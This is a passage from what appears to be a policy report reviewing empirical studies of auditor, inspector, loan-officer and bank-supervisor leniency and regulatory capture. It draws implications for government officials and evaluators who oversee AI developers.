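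In the first of the two experiments, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Moore and colleagues paid some advisers a flat fee and others an amount that depended on the sale price, while a third group could hope for more work from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the advisers' private valuations. Even advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their client's side, although they had something to gain from accuracy and nothing to gain from helping the client.

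The other experiment varied how well advisers knew their clients, which makes it the most direct test of familiarity among these studies. Some advisers never met their client, some sat next to them but only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about things like their home towns and hobbies. All advisers received $9. The two sides' private valuations again differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, but a closer relationship did not significantly increase the gap.

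This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't matter, because there were only 56 advisers across the three conditions. Those who never met their client leaned $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the rest. Chance could easily have produced a difference of that size. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the difference of about half a million dollars in the opposite direction to almost $5 million, so meeting the client could have had no effect or a very large one. The meetings also involved only a few minutes of small talk, which is a poor proxy for a year of weekly calls.

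The advisers knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated by how much. In the familiarity experiment, sellers' advisers thought it had raised their valuations by $1.1 million, but those valuations were $2.4 million above the experts' figure. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.6 million, but they were $2.6 million below. Advisers could also bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and 57% did, but only 25% were that close.

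Moore and colleagues also gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference between the groups' own valuations was not statistically significant. Years of experience had no effect on the results.

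A gap of 8 percentage points is modest, but the auditors had good reasons to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They also had no real client to please.

The laboratory results have another possible explanation. An adviser who has just argued for a high price may repeat it in private simply to stay consistent, perhaps without any change in belief. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that professionals probably feel even more pressure to be consistent, and that people often come to believe what they have said in public.

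An AI official who helps to fix a developer's safeguards and then has to judge them moves between two roles in a similar way, though the official is not the developer's adviser. If the experiments are a guide, being honest and knowing about the problem would not be enough to correct for it.

### Having to explain yourself

One possible remedy is to make people justify their judgements to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the many experiments on this and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

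How people respond to having to explain their opinions depends mostly on the audience and the timing. They think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose own view they don't know. If they know the audience's view, the easiest thing is to agree with it. If they have already committed themselves to an opinion, they tend to look for ways to defend it.

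The same thing can happen to auditors. Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996), cited by Moore and colleagues, found that auditors were more likely to issue a favourable report if they felt accountable to the client than if they felt accountable to others in their own firm. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with the staff of several advertising agencies, found that accountability in a simulated meeting could lead people to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

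This suggests that contact could change an official's judgement without any gift or friendship. At first, an official who has to defend findings to a developer's engineers doesn't know what they will object to, so the official checks everything. After a year of meetings, the official can predict the objections and may soften or drop findings that would lead to an argument. The meetings could therefore improve the official's early reports but weaken later ones. A reviewer whose opinion the official can't predict might restore some of that early care, provided the official knows about the review before reaching a conclusion.

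What the reviewer asks about also matters. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments on the benefits of holding people to account for how they reached a decision rather than for how it turned out, and notes some issues that research has overlooked. Reviewing how AI officials reach their decisions may be the only practical option, because the harm from a model may take years to appear.

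### Auditors the plant can't choose

The experiment with the most realistic setting took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

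Under the existing system, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the licence of any auditor who filed false reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of the measurements.

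The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

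Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system. This gave Duflo and colleagues something that researchers of leniency rarely have, an independent measurement of the same thing at nearly the same time. The results for airborne particles show what was going on:

| Share of readings for airborne particles | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
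|---|---|---|
| Old system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors made up readings that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since the auditors' readings still clustered just below the limit more than the backcheck readings did.

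Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement. Higher income alone can't explain it either, because the firms could have spent the extra money on their other audits too.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. This is a substantial fall, since 0.13 standard deviations equals 89% of the legal limit for one common measure of water pollution. Part of the fall reflects a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

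The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If the plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor despite the backchecks. Without backchecks, a plant could secretly pay the auditor extra on top of the central fee. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

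There is some evidence about the separate parts of the new system, but it doesn't come from random assignment. Auditors in that system reported higher pollution from the start, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so bonuses can't explain the whole effect. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent backcheck at another plant, perhaps because they realised they could be checked at any plant.

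Random assignment stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, but it presumably also sent many auditors to plants where they knew nobody. The experiment can't show which of these mattered more. But auditors in both systems were supposed to visit each plant three times a year, so the reform made them more honest without reducing the required number of visits. If the same holds for AI, governments may be able to keep close contact and still get independent judgement by changing who selects and pays evaluators and who checks their work.

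Copying the reform would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than there was work for. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and random assignment means little with only two or three. Backchecks may be easier, since a second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model if the developer keeps it available. The testers would also need an agreed measurement, such as the particle concentration that Gujarat's auditors compared with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

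The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's powers. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had the electricity or water cut off at about 10%, so the worst polluters had reason to fear honest reports. A developer has less to fear from an honest report to the British or American testing bodies, which lack such powers. Paying evaluators from a central pool might therefore make their reports more accurate without making the models safer.

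### How far this carries over to AI officials

In a field experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied how US state legislators responded to emails about AI policy, randomly varying whether the message relied on a story or on expert information. They measured engagement, such as whether a legislator followed a link. But a legislator may click because they are worried, reassured or curious, so we can't tell from the results how much risk any of them would accept.

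No published experiment seems to have randomly varied how much contact AI officials have with developers. The Munich students took part for about an hour and earned about €12.50 on average. The advisers in Pittsburgh had no career at stake and could not be punished for a biased answer. Officials have legal duties, colleagues who check their work and reputations to protect, all of which may make them harder to sway. But their relationships with developers last for years, and a developer can return a favour later, which Malmendier and Schmidt deliberately made impossible in their experiment. The effects on officials could therefore be larger or smaller than those in the laboratory.

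The Gujarat auditors were doing their actual jobs for actual clients, but they were private contractors whose income depended on the firms they judged. In that respect they are much more like outside evaluators hired by AI developers than like civil servants, whose salaries don't depend on the developer. The reform would therefore have less to fix among civil servants.

The laboratory experiments also did not test the main argument for contact, which is that officials learn from it. In Munich, the gift contained no information about the products. In Pittsburgh, an adviser who got to know a client learned nothing more about the company for sale. Removing information let the experimenters be confident that any effect came from gratitude or loyalty, but it also meant that contact could not improve anyone's judgement. The results show that a relationship can bias a decision, but not whether an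 official who also learns something from the relationship judges better or worse overall.

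## What inspection records and advisory committee votes show

Unlike the participants in most of those experiments, inspectors go back to the same places and learn about them, so their records should show what happens when familiarity and knowledge grow together. But fewer violations on a repeat visit could reflect friendship, learning or a safer plant. They could also mean that the inspector was tired of the place, or checked the same areas as last time and missed what was new.

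Learning could plausibly explain why experienced inspectors cite fewer violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) draws on research by Bardach and Kagan that describes new inspectors as nit-pickers who cite everything because they can't yet tell which violations are dangerous. If that is right, an experienced inspector's shorter list could be the better one.

### When the same inspector returns

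The simplest way to check whether a place has really improved is to send a different inspector. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) uses restaurant hygiene records from Florida to compare the violations an inspector noted on a second visit with those a new inspector then reported. The new inspector reported 13–18% more.

Restaurants getting cleaner can't easily explain this, because a new inspector should notice the improvement too. Jin and Lee adjusted for how strict each inspector usually is, and they think the most likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit.

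Another change in Florida fits that explanation. The state gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations, and Lee and Jin found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that inspectors then detected 11% more. The device doesn't change how inspectors feel about restaurant owners, so inattention probably explains a good part of what they miss. But the inspection record is the same whether an inspector never looks at a dirty counter, sees it and keeps quiet, or decides that it doesn't matter.

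Short and colleagues studied private auditors who check working conditions in factories that supply international brands. One large auditing company gave the researchers the results of 16,795 audits, carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time and accounted for how many times it had been audited before.

That adjustment matters because violations fell with every audit, whoever did it. Auditors found about 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and about 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Beyond this decline, a team found 4% fewer violations if at least one member had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Without the adjustment, familiarity would have seemed to cause a much larger drop, most of which would have happened anyway.

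The company told Short and colleagues that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, so factories were probably not getting the auditors they liked. Short and colleagues say they can't identify why returning auditors report less. Some managers of auditing firms mentioned that auditors who know a factory can finish sooner, so returning auditors may report less because they spend less time inspecting, rather than because of friendship.

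The effect is much smaller than in Florida, perhaps because teams did nearly two thirds of the audits, and a colleague who was new to the factory could catch what the returning auditor missed. It is also half as large as the effect of who paid for the audit. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, which fits the Gujarat experiment.

Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though the increase shrank as experience grew. Repeat visits to the same factory had the opposite effect. So the records don't support a general worry about experienced inspectors, and any problem comes from knowing a particular site.

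### Recalls as a check on the inspector

Neither study can show whether the missing violations mattered, because that depends on what happened afterwards. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants with later recalls of the plants' products. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are "hard to manipulate".

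The study examined 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years. FDA inspections end in one of three grades. For drug plants, official action means the plant must improve, voluntary action means the FDA suggests improvements, and the third grade is no action (Gies College of Business, 2025). A well-informed inspector's grades should predict which plants will later have recalls.

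The grades predicted recalls mainly when the investigator was new to the plant. On repeat visits they were "not nearly as predictive", Ball says in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The plants also seem to have become riskier. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), the risk of a future recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second inspection of a plant and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is based on only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits for the 21% figure.

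Grades from investigators on their third visit to a plant were worse predictors of its future than grades from strangers, even though the returning investigators should have known the plant better. This is evidence against the theory that officials judge better as they learn.

It is less clear that the investigators became more lenient. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* reports no detectable link between the number of earlier visits and the chance of an official-action grade. But the estimate is so imprecise that each earlier visit could have reduced the odds of that grade by almost a fifth. Even if the grades did stay the same, they would have been too lenient if the plants were getting worse, and a count of grades would not show this.

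Enno Siemsen's explanation is that familiarity with the investigator may let plant managers relax their standards. The harm would then come from what the managers have learned about the investigator. AI developers could similarly notice which tests a government testing team always runs and which questions it never asks.

An analysis in the appendix found that a plant's previous grades and recent recalls didn't predict whether it would get a familiar investigator, so the FDA doesn't appear to have been sending the same people back to plants that were already in trouble. Plants making devices that needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval were more likely to get a familiar investigator, and the recall estimates adjust for that.

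Each additional consecutive visit by the same investigator was associated with a roughly 20% higher rate of recalls. But when an investigator returned after someone else had inspected the plant, the rate was lower. This second finding is based on only 423 visits, so it needs some caution. If it holds, an investigator's familiarity with a plant is harmless or even useful, provided that a colleague has inspected it in between.

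Ball and colleagues estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a 20% reduction, and cost the FDA $800,000 in extra travel. They project this from past inspections, and investigators may behave differently once they know about the rotation rule. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because somebody has to notice a defect and act on it, so a conscientious company might recall more products than a careless one.

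### Bad news before the successor arrives

In all of these studies, rotation could help simply because a newcomer notices what the old inspector had stopped noticing. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that the prospect of rotation can also help, even if no newcomer ever arrives.

The data come from the Argentine business of a large multinational bank and cover 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and gave it a monthly risk rating. Firms not in default were rated 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the riskiest. The bank's policy recommended moving a firm to a different officer after three years, so officers could predict when they were likely to lose a client, and the timing did not depend on how the client was doing.

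Officers who both made and monitored loans had a reason to hide problems. Reporting that a borrower is in trouble shows the bank that the officer is good at monitoring, but also that they may have made a bad loan. An officer who expects the bank to dwell on the bad loan will keep quiet and hope that the borrower recovers. But if the officer expects to be replaced, staying silent risks making them look bad at both lending and monitoring, because the successor didn't make the loan and gets credit for finding the problem.

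Hertzberg and colleagues measured how much the ratings revealed by comparing how often firms rated 1 and firms rated 2 went on to default within a year. Most firms also borrowed elsewhere, so the comparison could allow for the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month:

| Time with the same officer | Extra chance of default for a firm rated 2 instead of 1 |
|---|---|
| End of first year | 20 percentage points |
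| End of second year | 0 |
| End of third year | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, the difference between a rating of 1 and a rating of 2 added no information beyond other banks' ratings. Officers had also become too optimistic, giving good ratings to firms that were likely to default. In the third year, as the probable handover approached, they downgraded the weak firms and the ratings became informative again.

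New officers can't account for this recovery, because the original officers made the downgrades. The recovery also occurred among officers who ended up keeping their clients. About 42% of the relationships that reached the 34th month kept the same officer for the next three months, and until then their ratings had followed the same course as the rest.

The ratings got worse for two years, then improved sharply, and stopped improving once the likely date of the handover had passed. Officers getting to know their clients better would not alone explain this pattern, because knowledge should build up gradually and last. A separate computer rating, based on the accounts and other checkable facts that officers collected, was equally informative throughout, which suggests that officers were gathering information as usual and holding some of it back.

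The officers' careers explain why. After officers downgraded a borrower in the third year, the bank typically gave them 15% fewer firms. Downgrading a borrower soon after taking it over didn't hurt their careers. When a successor made the downgrade, it damaged the former officers' careers at least twice as much as reporting the problem themselves would have. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, didn't change their ratings as rotation approached.

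The officers' leniency seems to have come from protecting themselves, which none of the main theories of capture predicts, although the first two years alone might have suggested that they had grown fond of their clients. Hertzberg and colleagues think their results fit poorly with collusion between officers and borrowers, because the bank penalised established officers who reported bad news. If it had suspected collusion, it should have seen such reports as a sign of honesty. The case does resemble Laffont and Tirole's model in one respect, because the officers could suppress bad news but couldn't easily make it up.

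Unlike loan officers, most regulators don't make the decisions they later assess. AI testers who help repair a developer's safeguards may be an exception, because if they report that the safeguards don't work, they are partly reporting on their own work. Knowing that a second team will take over the file could make these testers more candid, for reasons unrelated to whether they like the developer.

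The threat would work only if the successor could detect the problem and the first team would suffer for having missed it. A successor who depended on the same developer for access might not be much of a threat. Rotation also loses soft information, and officers who expect to leave soon have less reason to collect any. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest rotating officers at random times, so that all of them face the threat but fewer have to move. The rotation rules for American bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors were written with some of these drawbacks in mind.

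More honest reporting led the bank to cut lending to firms that officers had downgraded, but it did not make the bank more cautious overall. Its average lending to the firms in the study rose during the third year, compared with what the same firms borrowed elsewhere, probably because it could now tell which borrowers were safe. Better information about AI models might similarly lead officials to approve more of them, even if the risk they were willing to accept stayed the same.

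### Votes on drugs

An inspection report depends on both what the inspector saw and what they were willing to let pass. Advisory committee votes come closer to isolating the second. The FDA asks panels of outside experts questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the members vote after reading the same documents and hearing the same presentations. If members with ties to a company vote differently from colleagues at the same meeting, the reason can't be that they were shown different evidence, although they may have brought different knowledge to it.

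*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of drug advisory committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict of interest, but committees very rarely excluded anyone. The link between conflicts and votes was weak. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the result at any meeting whose votes the study analysed.

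Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined the votes of almost 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had odds of voting in its favour about 1.5 times as high as members without ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for only that company, the odds were about five times as high. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

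With these odds, if a member without ties had a 60% chance of supporting a drug, a member tied only to the sponsor would have about a 69% chance, and a member on the sponsor's advisory board about an 88% chance. Few votes are close and most members have no tie to the sponsor, so effects of this size are compatible with Lurie and colleagues' finding that no result would have changed.

The advisory board result is the most relevant to regular contact, since board members meet the company's staff to discuss its plans. But the company also pays the board members, and it probably invites people who already think well of its research. The votes alone can't separate the effects of contact, pay and prior opinion.

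The drug votes concerned one sponsor's product at a time, so a member's ties to competitors could offset the tie to the sponsor. For a decision about a single company's AI model, it therefore seems sensible to prefer experts who work with several developers over those who work with one. That preference is less suitable when a panel considers whether to require safety tests from every developer, because all the companies may want the same answer, and an expert with ties to four of them would have more reason to agree than an expert with ties to one.

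Committee votes are also only advice. The FDA can overrule them, as it did in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

### Harms too rare to count

None of these studies measures the true level of risk. In Florida and in the factories, researchers saw only what inspectors wrote down, and a second inspector's list has the same limitation. Committee members with ties to a sponsor might even be right more often than the others, and checking this would take years of data on patient outcomes. Recalls and loan defaults come closest to an independent measure, because they happen whatever rating the official gave, but this evidence exists only in industries where failures are fairly common and recorded.

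Even there, only 80 of the 2,863 device recalls were in the FDA's most serious class, which covers defects that could well kill or badly injure someone. That is too few to reveal much about the effect of repeat visits, so the evidence on familiar inspectors is mostly about less serious defects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in failures, using the usual statistical threshold and two groups of equal size, researchers would need about 940 failures in total. With 80, they would have the same chance of detecting an increase only if it were about 87% or more.

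An inspector who overlooks an unlabelled bottle may be as careful as ever about a locked fire exit. Larger omissions may also follow small ones, but the inspection counts aren't enough to tell whether they do. The question matters more for AI than for restaurants, because the AI events that officials worry about most have happened rarely or never. If a tester's judgement of those events drifted over several years of weekly meetings, there would be no series of recalls to reveal it.

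## Supervisors stationed in banks and nuclear plants

The inspectors in those studies visited a site and then left, whereas resident supervisors work at one bank or nuclear plant for years. They therefore have the closest and longest contact with industry of any officials considered so far. Their record matters for AI because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

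At the largest American banks, a team of examiners works on the same institution all year. According to *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a research review by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, supervisors read a bank's internal reports, talk to its auditors, risk managers, executives and directors, and check whether its transactions follow its own rules. If they find a weakness, they can privately tell the bank what to fix. If the bank doesn't fix it, they can move on to public enforcement, fines or limits on the bank's growth.

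The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, usually at least two. They have an office on site, can go almost anywhere without notice, and follow the plant's repairs and daily meetings. Specialists from elsewhere in the NRC carry out the more technical inspections, and NRC headquarters makes the major licensing decisions.

Supervisors stationed in banks and nuclear plants work for agencies that can punish the firms they oversee. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, close contact is most likely to help when the regulator has this power.

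### How far examiners depart from the numbers

Researchers can check whether a bank examiner's rating differs from what the bank's accounts would suggest, though they can't easily tell what the examiner learned from being close to the bank. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings with accounts for 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. Each examination ended in a rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory).

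Their basic benchmark model predicts a bank's rating from its previous rating and five financial measures, such as its size, its equity and its return on assets. This explains 72.5% of the variation in ratings. For banks that publish more data, they added up to 28 further measures. They then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and compared it with the real one:

deviation = actual rating − predicted rating

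If the model predicts a 2, an examiner who gives a 3 is stricter than expected (a deviation of +1), and one who gives a 1 is more lenient (−1). Ignoring sign, the deviation averaged 0.219 grades. Deviations come in whole grades, so examiners must have given exactly the predicted rating at least 78% of the time.

Examiners departed from the benchmark slightly more often when they were in a better position to learn things that weren't in the accounts:

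| Comparison | Difference in average size of deviation |
|---|---|
| On-site examination instead of off-site | 0.027 grades larger |
| Examiner's office over 50 miles from the bank instead of under 25 | 0.033 grades smaller |
| Distant and off-site instead of close and on-site | about 0.07 grades smaller |
| Publicly traded bank instead of privately held | 0.042 grades smaller |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.027 grades amounts to about 27 more one-grade departures in every 1,000 examinations.

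It is also unclear whether the extra departures were improvements. One examiner might talk to a bank's managers, discover hidden losses and give a 3 instead of a 2. Another might come to like the managers and give a 1 instead of a 2. Both ratings would add the same amount to the average deviation, because the comparison ignores direction. So a larger deviation could come from better information or from a different judgement about the same information.

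Beyhaghi and colleagues think information is the better explanation, because working on site made a difference mainly at privately held banks, about which the public knows least. This is reasonable, but a friendly examiner may also find it easier to be generous to a bank that has no share price to check the rating against. The effect of working on site also weakened when they compared different examiners at the same bank, while the effect of distance remained.

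The benchmark is also limited in detecting slow drift because it includes the bank's previous rating, and so partly carries forward any leniency in that rating. Suppose a bank deserves a 3, received a 3 last year, and has a predicted rating of 2.9. If a lenient examiner had given it a 2 last year, the basic model would predict about 2.2 instead, which rounds to 2. Another 2 this year would then count as no deviation. If examiners were too generous to this bank for ten years, the measure would show it only in the first year.

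The study also doesn't test whether it matters how long an examiner has known a bank. Half of the banks had less than about $600 million in assets, and the very largest left the sample after 2018, when they moved to a different rating system. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of being near a bank than about the effect of spending years inside one.

### Strict examiners and lenient years

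Some examiners were consistently stricter than others. An examiner who had rated other banks one grade more harshly than the benchmark on average rated the next bank about a quarter of a grade more harshly. Beyhaghi and colleagues say that the Federal Reserve assigns examiners mostly by availability, and they found no sign that strict examiners got banks with worse previous ratings. The examiners probably differ at least partly in their tolerance for risk. Replacing one senior person at a small AI testing body could therefore change the body's findings even if its contact with developers stayed the same.

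Examiners as a group also varied in strictness over time. The average deviation, now counting its sign, fell to −0.28 grades during the 2007–2009 financial crisis and rose to +0.08 in 2014, after Congress had passed stricter banking laws. Ratings were fairly lenient again in the years before several banks failed in 2023. Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret these swings as changes in regulators' tolerance for risk, because examiners' access to information is unlikely to have changed so suddenly.

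The benchmark may also work badly in a crisis. The model treats a given set of accounts the same way in 2008 as in 2018, but the accounts may not mean the same thing in both years. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that the effect of distance was stable across periods, but this doesn't show that the benchmark was stable.

If this account of the swings is right, an official's tolerance for risk may depend more on the mood of the time than on any relationship with a firm. If an AI official became more relaxed between 2024 and 2026, an observer would need to check whether officials who had little contact with developers changed in the same way.

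When a bank's rating was one grade more lenient than predicted, the share of its assets in bad loans, which averaged 1.3%, later rose by 0.1 percentage points. Some of these banks may have been heading for trouble anyway, since a bank with poor accounts has more room to receive a lenient rating. Still, the result counts against the idea that lenient examiners were usually better informed. If they had been lenient because they knew something good about a bank, it should have had fewer bad loans than expected.

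### Two supervisors for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) compares federal and state supervisors of the same banks, so it doesn't need a statistical benchmark. The comparison is possible because federal and state examiners take turns at many American banks, usually for 12 or 18 months each. The schedule is fixed in advance, so neither side gets a bank only when it is in trouble.

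Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did between 1996 and 2010. State examiners partly undid this by upgrading banks more often. They disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, which leaves examiners the most discretion.

State leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and a bank that its state treated especially leniently was more likely to fail later. This makes it harder to argue that state examiners were more lenient simply because they knew more about local banks.

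Local unemployment was the best predictor of state regulators' leniency, apparently because they worried that cracking down on banks would hurt the local economy. They also had less money and fewer skilled staff than federal regulators. Their leniency doesn't seem to have come from close relationships with bankers, and Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank.

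The 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* suggested that capture might explain part of the gap between state and federal ratings. The gap was wider for larger banks, which pay higher fees to state regulators, and those regulators might not want to lose the income. Agarwal and colleagues called their evidence far from conclusive, and the later version emphasises the local economy and resources instead. Even when supervisors examine the same bank under the same rules on a fixed schedule, showing that one is more lenient is much easier than showing why.

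Officials who regulate AI could be lenient for the same reason as the state examiners. A government that expects AI companies to bring jobs and investment may tolerate more risk from them, and so may its officials, even those who have never met anyone from the companies.

Stricter supervision also has drawbacks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis. Some banks happened to have a federal examiner early on, which led to stricter supervision throughout the crisis. These banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%. Regulators closed the failing ones about a year sooner, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. But the strictly supervised banks cut their lending, including types of lending that had held up relatively well. Correia and colleagues conclude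 that some temporary leniency in a crisis can be the best policy.

They also found that supervisors' ratings were very good at predicting which banks would fail within a year, although this is weaker evidence of good judgement because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes. Still, it suggests that when supervisors delayed closing a bank, they often knew it was in trouble. They may have estimated the risk well and delayed because they were willing to tolerate it.

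### When the supervisor moves further away

Studies of closed supervisory offices suggest that closeness does not mainly make supervisors lenient. If it did, banks should become safer when an agency closes a regional office and staff further away take over their supervision. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found that the greater distance weakened oversight and made banks riskier, according to a summary by Beyhaghi and colleagues. Hirtle and Kovner review this paper and three others and report that banks generally became riskier and less profitable after an office closed.

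The closure studies are probably the best evidence in banking that the benefits of closeness outweigh its harms, but they don't show that familiarity is harmless. A distant office may pay less attention to a bank, so the closures may have changed the amount of supervision as well as the relationship. The ideal study of familiarity would compare a supervisor who had known the bank for ten years with an equally attentive newcomer in the same office.

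This suggests that cutting regulators' contact with AI developers would be a poor way to prevent capture, because developers might take more risks if they expected less scrutiny.

### Jobs at the bank

Hirtle and Kovner call the evidence mixed on whether supervisors go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. They say recent work suggests that capture "might not play a large role" in the United States and Europe.

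Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used public career records to follow people moving between banks and regulators. They found that movement in both directions was strongest when enforcement was heavy. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, supervisors should have moved to banks mostly when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues think that banks facing tough regulators want to hire people who understand the rules. In that case, the prospect of a bank job could even make supervisors stricter, because banks would be more likely to hire those known for expertise and rigour.

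But these records of who moved and when don't show whether a particular examiner softened a particular report. They also provide little evidence about cultural capture, which can happen without anyone changing jobs. Hirtle and Kovner list the revolving door as a good subject for further research, and they work for an institution whose own supervisors have been accused of capture.

There is more worrying evidence outside banking. *Bank Supervision* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a 2018 study of patent examiners by Tabakovic and Wollmann. According to GAO, examiners granted lower-quality patents to clients of law firms in the regions where the examiners later worked. They seem to have been trying to please future employers rather than the companies whose applications they were judging. An AI official could also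 want to impress a consultancy or evaluation company that works for developers, so a rule covering only jobs at developers might miss part of the problem.

One possible safeguard is to recheck the work of examiners who leave. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises most American banks, has a policy of doing this when the examiner in charge of a bank takes a job there within 18 months of examining it. But GAO found that the FDIC had no process for asking departing examiners where they were going. The agency relied on examiners to withdraw from an examination if they were negotiating for a job at the bank, so it could miss anyone who started negotiating after the examination ended.

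### Two accounts from inside the New York Fed

In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, which supervises many of the country's largest banks, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed its staff and reported that many were afraid to speak up. Managers wanted consensus, and successive rounds of review watered down examiners' findings. Supervisors were also too deferential to the banks. One person told him that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in.

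In three weeks, a new examiner is unlikely to make close friends at a bank, but can notice how other examiners treat the bank and what happens to people who disagree. If that is how it happened, the problem would have spread among examiners through the regulator's own culture.

Beim recommended hiring people who would speak their minds. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her conclusion. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

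Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, the senior supervisor stationed at Goldman described Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". His team questioned Goldman gently about the deal and didn't stop it.

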